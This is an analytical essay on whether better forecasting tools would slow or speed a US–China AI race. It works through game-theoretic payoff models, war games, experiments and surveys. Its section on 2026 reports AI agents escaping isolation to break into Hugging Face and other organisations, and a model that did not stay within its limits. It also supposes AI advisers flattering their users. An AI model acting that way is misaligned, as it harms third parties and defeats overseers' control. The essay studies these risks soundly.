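| Tools teach actors little about value | 2% | 10 | 5% | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Falls by 0.2 |
| Tools teach actors much about value | 10% | 10 | 5% | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Rises by 0.6 |
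| Tools teach actors little about anything | 2% | 10 | 1% | 8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Rises by 0.12 |

With c at 10, r at 5 percent and b at 8, the tools break even when v is 4 percent.

These terms also clarify the objection that the replies prove too much. Suppose the critic believes the case in which v is 10 percent, and the defender answers that actors would learn nearly everything anyway. If that cuts both v and r to a fifth, as in the last row of the table, the tools do less harm but are still harmful. Cutting v and r in the same proportion can never make harmful tools beneficial. The answer can do that only if it cuts v much more than r, so the defender has to claim that the danger is harder to see than the value.

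The replies that AI's value will become obvious and that the key actors already know it both concern v. The reply that better reasoning reveals the danger concerns r, and perhaps v, because an actor who sees the danger may decide not to pursue the value. None of the three concerns c, which depends on how bitter the rivalry is and how far a small lead decides its outcome. The size of b depends on what caution achieves, especially on whether one country's caution helps if its rivals carry on.

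The surveys don't provide estimates of v or r, because both terms describe behavior and the surveys mostly measured beliefs. But they suggest that neither term is close to zero for American officials, who apparently have more to learn about the pace of AI and disagree widely about whether people can control it. The terms also differ between countries. If accurate forecasts would calm officials in Washington but alarm those in Beijing, r could be larger than v in one country and smaller in the other.

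But adding up separate results for each country would be misleading, because the terms affect one another. Caution may achieve less during a race, when officials have reasons to override it. If b were 3 instead of 8 in the first case, the tools would add 0.2 points of risk and remove only 0.15, doing harm overall unless c had fallen too. A government might also act on both lessons at once, speeding up its own programme while paying for more safety research, but these can only appear in the formula as two unrelated changes.

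The formula also leaves out timing. If a government learned the value of AI in 2027 and the danger in 2030, the formula would count the government's later caution as a full benefit of the tools, even though three years of racing might have made that caution useless. A tool that gets better at measuring what AI can do before it gets better at judging the risks could cause this delay.

Better reasoning could also make r negative by persuading people that the danger is smaller than they feared. If that view is right, b is small and they lose little by relaxing, but if it is wrong, the tool has removed caution they needed. The formula also ignores other good the tools might do, such as helping a government avoid an accident when it is already racing.

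Researchers could roughly estimate v and r by testing a forecasting tool on officials, if they asked about loss of control as well as strategic value and had each official divide an imaginary budget between faster development and safety work. They couldn't measure c or b this way, because those depend on how rival governments would behave in a real race.

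## Does understanding the danger give a reason not to race?

One reply is that better reasoning reveals the danger of AI as well as the prize. This could establish more than the other two replies, which at best show that epistemic tools do little harm. It doesn't assume altruism, because even a state that cares only about its own survival loses if AI escapes everyone's control.

### Why the reasons to race are also reasons not to

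In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) answer people who want the United States to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all kinds of thinking) before China does. They accept the plan's assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

The plan assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power. It also assumes that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and know what superintelligence could do. A government has reason to race only if the advantage exists and the government knows about it.

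If both assumptions are true and an American project is close to success, China's government would see it as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could, hoping to keep the war limited, or it might steal the research and keep up. Better American security would make theft harder but leave an attack as China's main way to avoid defeat.

The assumptions also make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's too. And for a lead to be decisive, AI would have to improve so fast that rivals couldn't catch up, which would leave researchers very little time to work out how to control each new system. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if the case for racing is right, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

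Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its AI would concentrate power at home. The company or officials in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, so the country might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

Someone who expects an enormous prize should therefore also expect enormous danger. Karnofsky's friend, who understood the power of AI but ignored the danger, made a mistake that better reasoning should correct. But the argument is much weaker against people who expect less. A government that thinks AI will give it a large but temporary lead can want that lead badly without expecting a desperate attack or a system that becomes too powerful to control. Most of what officials say in public fits this more modest belief.

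### What ignorance prevents

Katzke and Futerman assume that states know what is at stake, so their paper can also be read as describing dangers that ignorance would prevent. They think a country could race without a serious risk of war in only a few circumstances, one of which is that its rivals haven't "woken up" to superintelligence. They set this case aside because a country with such rivals would have no reason to race.

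That conclusion seems hasty. American companies compete with one another and for investors' money, and would probably keep racing even if nobody in Beijing had heard of AGI. If China's leaders don't expect superintelligence, they have no reason to bomb a data centre to prevent it. An epistemic tool that convinced them it was coming could create a new risk of war.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar concession. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and think this complacency may hide the risk of losing control while reducing the risk of preventive war. They give other reasons to doubt that war would break out. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless.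 They think an attack would be most likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate.

That last point is a reason not to rely on China's leaders remaining ignorant. If the work continues, they will notice eventually, possibly when superintelligence is nearly finished and there is no time left to negotiate. Their ignorance also would not keep an American system under control or stop a few Americans from using it to seize power.

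### Two governments and a threshold

An example with invented payoffs shows how much belief in the danger can discourage racing. Two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 50. A catastrophe gives both 0. Both governments believe that racing, by one or both of them, has a probability q of ending in catastrophe. If either races, each government's expected payoff is therefore the figure above multiplied by 1 − q.

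| q | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Confidence in the other's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 90 | 18 | 45 | No confidence is enough |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 12 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 25 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 30 | 6 | 15 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 6% |

When q is 0.1, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 90 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 45 instead of 18 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get 45, although each would get 60 if both held back.

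When q is 0.5, racing alone brings only 50, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, so a government that trusts the other to hold back will hold back too. The threshold is q = 0.4, where 100 × (1 − q) equals 60. But mutual racing remains stable above that point, because a government that expects the other to race still prefers the 25 from racing to the 10 from holding back. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, and other writers call it a stag hunt.

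The last column shows how sure a government must be of the other's restraint. If q is 0.5 and the government puts the chance of that restraint at p, holding back is worth 60p + 10(1 − p) and racing is worth 50p + 25(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.6. A government that believes more strongly in the danger needs less assurance, but in this example it always needs some. Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that inspections needn't be perfect if a race would be much worse than mutual restraint.

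They are fairly optimistic about getting such assurance. Arms treaties often fail because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose a country's defences. They think a treaty on AI in general would fail for this reason, but that a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that outsiders could spot them without seeing any secrets. That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Companies now build enormous data centres for ordinary business, and satellite images can't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors who could find out would also learn who was ahead, which can be dangerous in a close race.

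Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one puts q at 0.6 and the other at 0.1, the less worried one will race whatever the other does. Knowing this, the more worried one expects 20 from racing and 8 from holding back, so it races too. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cooperation likewise depends on a shared assessment of the risk.

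In their model, making second place more valuable also makes restraint easier. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, c the loss to both countries if either one speeds up, and x the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one. Mutual restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, c must be more than 24. If B were 60, c would only have to be more than 12. A treaty that shared the benefits of AGI could therefore make restraint possible between governments that aren't especially frightened. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks which accumulate during a race could create conditions for cooperation.

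The critic can best use the two-government example by changing the prize. If both governments reasoned better and concluded that winning alone was worth 150 instead of 100, the threshold for restraint would rise from 40 to 60 percent. A government whose estimate of the danger rose from 30 to 50 percent at the same time would understand both the prize and the danger better than before, but it would still race because its estimate would remain 10 points below the threshold.

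### When the race has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the possible catastrophe makes no difference to the choice between launching and waiting. Suppose the winner takes everything, and let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss to each side from a catastrophe, and I the cost of the investment. The side that launches first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The side that waits expects −(1 − π)D, because a catastrophe hits it just as hard. The D term is the same for both, so it cancels out when either side compares the two options.

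With V at 100, π at 0.5, I at 5 and D at 1,000, launching is worth −455 and waiting −500. With D at 10,000, the figures are −4,955 and −5,000. Launching brings a large expected loss in both cases, but the loss is 45 smaller than from waiting. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational competitors launch despite an expected loss, and shows that this region grows as D grows.

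The result assumes that if one side waits, the other launches just as hastily. But in the same model, AI becomes safer the longer people work on it before launch. If one side's waiting let the other slow down a little, raising π from 0.5 to 0.55, waiting would be worth −450, which is better than launching. The larger D is, the smaller the increase in π needed. So knowing about the danger matters if one side's restraint makes the other less hurried.

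Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to their modeling a choice made before the race begins. His model probably fits the leading AI companies better, since they are already competing hard. Abraham and colleagues' model may still fit governments, especially if China's leaders haven't yet decided to pursue AGI no matter what. If so, a warning is much more useful to a government that hasn't committed itself than to a company about to launch.

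### Governments that would take the gamble

Someone can fully understand the danger and still choose to race. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the American government thinks these outcomes are equally bad, it faces a 10 percent chance of disaster by racing and a 20 percent chance by stopping, so it races.

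This choice depends on how likely a secret Chinese project is and how bad Chinese dominance would be, and better reasoning could change both judgements. Stopping would be safer if inspections reduced the chance of a secret project to 5 percent, or if Chinese dominance were much less bad than a catastrophe. If a Chinese project carried the same 10 percent risk of losing control, stopping would be better as long as dominance was less than about 44 percent as bad as catastrophe. Whether a rival could dominate everyone else, and for how long, is partly a factual question, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power are relevant to it.

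In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem before restraint becomes attractive. In their model, a state can pause development or race, and a win by racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and capability matters much more than luck. If a catastrophe seems less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. They call this "Preemption", because fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. This is possible here, unlike in the two-government example, because a state that pauses may still win, and win safely.

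If losing is less bad, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Reassuring a government that coming second would be tolerable may therefore do as much good as frightening it. Roussel and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be, though their model gives both sides the same belief. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a ban.

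Some leaders may want the gamble for personal reasons. In the comments on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one reader points out that building superintelligence quickly could let a person in power live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. An old ruler who thinks this way hasn't misunderstood anything. Seeing the odds in a forecasting tool couldn't make him care about people who will outlive him. Other institutions would have to restrain him, and understanding the odds would help them do it.

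### Each side may think its own project is the safe one

Fear of AI can be a motive for building it. If a company thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, then with the figures above, launching first looks better than waiting by 155. Of this, 100 comes from keeping the rival's more dangerous system out of the world. Tan calls this part the "saviour premium", and it equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of being safe. The company that takes catastrophe most seriously therefore has the most reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI.

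Better reasoning can help when two companies each believe they are the safer one, because at least one of them must be wrong. An outside evaluator that tested both could tell them so. But the evaluator might also find that one really is safer, which would give that company a real reason to go first.

Being safer than a rival is a good reason to race only if the rival will go ahead anyway. If both can agree to stop, a company has to compare its own project with both stopping, and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe looks much worse in that comparison. Companies that believe in the danger therefore have a reason to seek an agreement before arguing that they should race because they are safer. But confidence in their own safety work may make them try less hard to find one.

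### If the danger turns out to be small

Governments might learn from an accurate tool that they have less to fear than they thought. In the two-government example, a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.05 would make both race, but the race would also be much less harmful. Compared with mutual restraint, each government would lose 60 − 50(1 − q) = 10 + 50q, which is 12.5 when q is 0.05 and 35 when q is 0.5.

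Restraint may even be a mistake in the case that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls "Deadlock", where the danger is so low that both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause. If a mutual pause were worth only 45 in the example, perhaps because it delayed new medicines, then at q = 0.05 both governments would be better off racing, which would bring them 47.5 each.

A more accurate forecast can do harm when the true q is just below the threshold. Suppose both governments put q at 0.45 and have agreed on restraint, and then a better forecast correctly lowers their estimate to 0.35. Racing alone is now worth 65 to each of them, so the agreement is no longer stable. If it collapses, each loses 27.5 and the world faces a 35 percent chance of catastrophe, even though neither government has made an error or ignored the danger. Advocates of epistemic tools therefore can't claim that more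 accurate beliefs always lead to more caution, because here they remove caution that was doing a great deal of good.

The width of this range depends on how bad people think a catastrophe would be. According to the same post, the threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Its author, who teaches philosophy, considers nine times a conservative figure. But only about a quarter of the security experts in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. The question wasn't about the danger of a race, but the answers don't suggest that most American officials are already past the threshold.

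### Advisers that warn against the race

The reply would be stronger if rival leaders could get the same credible warning at the same time. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, proposes that AI advisers could provide it. He expects that advisers with reliable, shared methods for finding the truth would identify existential risks, perhaps including superintelligent AI, and help humanity coordinate a response.

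In a later post he describes how this might work. AI systems would analyse policies for decision-makers throughout society, run simulations, and predict the likely results of each choice, including any uncontrolled intelligence explosion. These systems would be powerful but not superhuman, and would at least roughly share their users' aims.

Goldhaber admits that this could fail in several ways. Developers have an incentive to train their systems not to voice concerns about AI development. An adviser might also tell its users what they want to hear. He compares a good adviser to a doctor, who puts a patient's health before the patient's wishes and also has duties to the public. Different groups might also listen to different advisers, so some would hold back while others raced ahead. He suggests testing whether AI systems reason honestly and giving them shared bodies of knowledge to reason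 from.

The last of these failures is the most serious for the caution reply, because one government's ignorance of the danger can make both race. Shared advisers would be a good remedy if rivals trusted them, but a Chinese leader has obvious reasons to distrust an American system that advises him to slow down. Advisers built separately in each country would be more convincing if they reached the same conclusion.

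An honest adviser that served only one government might recommend racing, a further difficulty that Goldhaber doesn't list. Suppose it put q at 0.5 and saw an even chance that the other government would hold back. In the two-government example, restraint would then be worth 35 and racing 37.5. The adviser could warn that the race was likely to end in disaster and still have to say that joining it was the government's better option. To change that advice, someone would have to raise the chance of the other side's restraint above 60 percent, for instance by negotiating inspections that both governments trusted.

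## What have people done once they saw the dangers?

In theory, a government that understands the danger of AI may hold back if it trusts its rivals to do the same. The theory can't show how often such trust exists, or whether frightened people behave as sensibly as the governments in the examples. Evidence about real people comes from war games, laboratory experiments, the founders of the leading AI companies, and the events of 2026, when AI systems broke into real computers and the people in charge had to decide what to do next.

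### Experts who raced anyway

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams compete, two as the US and Chinese governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policies and which AI research to fund, and it can keep either choice secret. By the end, one or more teams can often build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then usually determines whether the outcome is good.

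Most players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 sessions, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. If understanding the danger were enough to prevent a race, these players should rarely have raced.

In the games, when research was public, the companies almost always tried to outpace one another. They spent a fair amount of time telling governments how important AI and its safety were, but they often neglected safety in their own laboratories, either leaving it until the very end or trying to get governments to pay for it. In most games, governments backed their own country's companies with money, contracts or partnerships, so hearing about the danger along with the potential gains didn't keep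 them out of the race. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

The best outcomes came when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years of game time, and signed treaties with strict verification. Talks that began near the end usually failed, and players often broke agreements made in a hurry. This helps defenders of epistemic tools answer the objection about timing, because learning of the danger a year earlier may be what makes a treaty possible. In some games, though, governments took strong safety measures at first and then turned to other goals.

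The game can't show that real leaders would behave this way. Its rules gave each team its own conditions for winning, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would pull ahead unless governments stepped in. The study reports the recollections of three people who had designed the game and judged the results of players' moves. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. The groups that played included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and students, but the study doesn't identify any of them as a government.

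Role-play is also hard to interpret, because an expert who is terrified of AI may still play a company's chief executive recklessly if she thinks a real one would be reckless. The races may therefore show what informed people expect of leaders rather than what leaders would do if they were equally well informed. Without a comparison group of players who knew nothing about the danger, nobody can tell whether the experts raced less than other people would have.

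### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND's exercises come closer to real decision-makers. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours acting as the president's senior national security advisers. They face an AI crisis, hear how it develops, and recommend a response.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

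The players' recommendations followed their beliefs. Those who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response.

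This exercise comes about as close as anyone has to observing both effects together. Players who believed in the prize tended to recommend racing, as the critic predicts, and those who believed in the danger tended to recommend restraint, as the defender predicts. But Predd and colleagues don't say how many players held each view, so we can't tell which effect was larger. We also can't tell whether the beliefs caused the recommendations, since someone who already favours diplomacy may talk more about shared dangers because they strengthen the case for it.

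A scenario called Robot Insurgency deals better with that last problem, because the same players had to consider several explanations for one event. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, ran it four times in 2025. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and machinery, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. If China had done it, players said, it was an act of war, and the United States should prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If an AI system was acting on its own, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players saw these two responses as incompatible. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

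So belief in a danger to both countries could turn an enemy into a partner. But the players wanted a partner for an emergency, and agreeing to clean up after an accident is much easier than agreeing to build less powerful AI. The exercise also had no Chinese team, so it couldn't test whether China would cooperate.

Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven who had served at the most senior level. The rest were analysts. Officials in a conference room know that nobody will die or lose an election because of what they recommend, but their experience makes these runs better evidence than a student game.

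RAND could improve this evidence by giving a randomly chosen half of its groups a briefing on loss of control, and the other half a briefing of the same length on something else. It could then see whether the warning changed what the groups recommended. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on AI-generated viruses, with 119 participants in all. Ten groups would be too few for a firm answer, because people in a group influence each other. Girven, who works on RAND's exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which might be enough.

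### When players know the exact risk

A laboratory experiment can vary the danger while keeping everything else the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a one in five chance of ending each round.

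Players knew the risk of making unsafe choices. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices they had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a 60 percent maximum, for instance, someone who chose the unsafe option half the time faced a 30 percent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. They found no significant difference, and people often chose the unsafe option even at 90 percent. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict how they would play either.

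The rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. If the other player had just made an unsafe choice, the odds of a player choosing unsafely rose by roughly 85 to 90 percent. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that raises the probability of an unsafe choice from 50 to about 65 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was less robust. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, not only on individual risk.

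They found these patterns while exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anybody relies on them. Comparing 60 with 90 percent is also a rather weak test of whether warnings work, because people may see both as very risky. A forecasting tool that raised a minister's estimate of the danger from 1 to 20 percent might matter more.

The danger in the experiment also hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit the careful side too. The experiment suggests that people respond strongly to what a rival does, even when their own caution would keep them safe. It is also somewhat encouraging that players were more likely to switch to the safe option after their rival had chosen it.

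### What warnings do to public opinion

The clearest experiment on messages about an AI race is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity.

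Only the version with Musk made a clear difference. With it, agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI fell by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, which is mildly reassuring if you fear that talk of a race will create support for one. But everyone in the study had already read that a race was beginning, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of hearing that for the first time. Hawking's version contained much the same warning as Musk's and also had little effect, so Musk's result may be partly due to who gave the warning, or to chance.

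The answers also show that people can easily hold both attitudes. Of those who agreed that the United States should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages, 29 percent also wanted more investment in military AI. Across everyone in the study, support for one policy was almost unrelated to support for the other. The respondents answered several years before ChatGPT, so a new version of the experiment would be worth funding.

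More recent studies have measured changes in beliefs about the danger. At the Harvard event on AI and extinction mentioned earlier, 89 people answered the same questions before and after the discussion. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60 percent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20 percent lowered it. Afterwards, 96 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

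Nate Soares, one of the study's two authors, also co-wrote the book the event was about. Everyone in the room heard the arguments, so there is no comparison group. People may also have returned to their old opinions by the following week. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts is plausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who read short pieces about AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. An epistemic tool that explained the danger would probably most affect people who had never thought about it, including many ministers.

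It is less clear what those people would then support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI were more in favour of regulating it, as were people who thought it riskier. Support was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that Americans more familiar with AI thought it more important for their country to lead the world in it, even after adjusting for sex, education and age.

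The same people could want both strict rules and an American lead. RAND asked about familiarity with products such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, and someone can use these every day without having thought about loss of control. Neither survey shows that learning about AI causes either attitude. But RAND's result suggests that the first thing people learn from using AI is that it is useful, which is the critic's worry about Karnofsky's friend.

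Americans tend to favor caution when pollsters make them choose. In an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. In June, voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred mandatory safety standards to each alternative they were offered, including a ban. Voters seem to want companies to build AI carefully rather than stop. But their answers had no consequences for them, and they might quickly change their minds if China really took the lead and gave a frightening demonstration of it.

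### The founders who were afraid of AI

Critics can point to a more worrying example, the AI companies. Several founders of these companies feared the technology before they began to build it. There is much more evidence that early warnings helped start the companies than the comment mentioned earlier.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had studied superintelligent machines for his doctorate, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an important early investor in DeepMind, through a conference run by the institute now called MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, was already warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind, was also worried about the risk.

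OpenAI is an even clearer example. In early 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he emailed Elon Musk that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. The email became public years later, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman and Musk helped launch the company in December 2015. In 2021, people who had left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, founded Anthropic.

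Altman later credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have enjoyed saying so, because Yudkowsky had become one of OpenAI's harshest critics, but his account fits what he wrote to Musk at the time.

Unlike Karnofsky's friend, these founders had taken in both halves of the argument, and they repeated both in public. Altman's email shows how fear of AI can lead someone to build it, once they also believe that somebody else will build it anyway. A forecasting tool that accurately estimated the danger wouldn't have changed that belief, and if it had also confirmed that Google was far ahead, it might have made him more determined to build.

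The usual reply is that companies would have built powerful AI even if nobody had warned about its dangers. Google started its own deep learning group in 2011, and academics in Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition that convinced the industry in 2012. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. All of them could see that the work was interesting and profitable without fearing extinction.

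That reply is fairly convincing about whether powerful AI would have arrived, but much less convincing about when. Google had chatbots before ChatGPT and was slower to release them. Without OpenAI, it might have waited longer, and the commercial race that began in late 2022 might have started a year or more later. But these companies also employed many of the first people paid to work on AI safety, and developed some of the main methods for making language models follow instructions. If only people without such fears had built AI, there might have been more time but fewer people using that time well.

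Nobody can rerun the 2010s to find out. It is also hard to know how typical the founders were, because people who read the same warnings and decided not to build AI left no companies to count. Thousands may have become more cautious. But a few founders with access to rich investors can outweigh them, so even a warning that makes most people more careful can speed up a technology. Governments differ from founders in that only a handful of them matter, and most already have rivals they distrust.

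### What the accidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. A few days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

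Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models.

These pauses are the best evidence yet that leading developers will give up some speed when they see a danger. They cost money, and no law required them. But visible accidents prompted them, and supporting the reply about better reasoning would take cases where people slowed down because an argument or forecast had convinced them. The companies had kept going for years while their own staff warned about loss of control. They may also have paused partly out of commercial interest, since a company whose systems attack strangers'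 computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers.

One decision came closer to what the defender needs. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had shown that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The company acted on evidence about what a system might do after its release, and better tools for testing and forecasting would produce more such evidence. But after such a summer, OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid another embarrassment, and nobody outside the company can say whether the same test results would have stopped a release in January.

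Researchers and engineers who signed August's open letter about losing control of AI gave up far less than a company would by delaying a product, and most of them had no power to delay one. Dario Amodei, who does have that power, published an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

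Amodei was reasoning in public about a danger, which is what the defender hopes better tools will encourage. He proposed that Anthropic accept outside evaluators on its own, but slowing down would require its competitors to do the same. In the two-government example, a government that believed in the danger and doubted the other side could sensibly take this position. It is also a convenient position for a company near the front of the race, which has less to lose from a slower pace than companies trying to catch up.

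Public pressure and commercial interest probably did more than an understanding of the danger to produce the accord that six American technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Most voters wanted the government to act, while the companies had good reason to prefer a promise to a law. The accord may still make AI safer if the auditors are competent and the companies listen to them. But it is weak evidence about whether people slow down once they understand the danger, because it doesn't call for slowing down.

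When Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He rejects the fear that AI could escape control, so the critic can't count him as someone who understood the danger and raced anyway. But he had seen the same accidents as everyone else, and if incidents on that scale didn't persuade him, a better forecast may not have done so either.

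He did agree to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments were to meet by November for a new dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. Both describe plans to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, though only the White House uses Trump's new name for AI.

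On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Rivals can exchange testing methods and warnings about accidents fairly safely, because these reveal less about who is ahead than inspections would. The channel would also be useful in a crisis like the one in Robot Insurgency, where players badly wanted to know whether China was behind the attack.

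It is hard to say why the governments agreed to a dialogue. The accidents had made the risk obvious, and prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. But the agreement also came out of a summit that dealt with tariffs and trade, where both leaders wanted something friendly to announce. Neither government promised to build anything more slowly, and Bessent warned against illusions about their differences. The dialogue therefore suggests that fear of accidents can get rivals talking while they continue to compete.

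### Fear, rivals and restraint

Awareness of the danger seems to make people want more caution. It made some of RAND's players favour an understanding with China, and it worried newcomers at Harvard. It has had less effect on what people do when they think a rival will go ahead. The players of Intelligence Rising mostly knew the risks and still raced, the pairs in the laboratory copied each other's unsafe choices, and Altman started a company because he thought Google would otherwise get there first. Each piece of evidence is weak alone, but they come from quite different settings and support the same conclusion.

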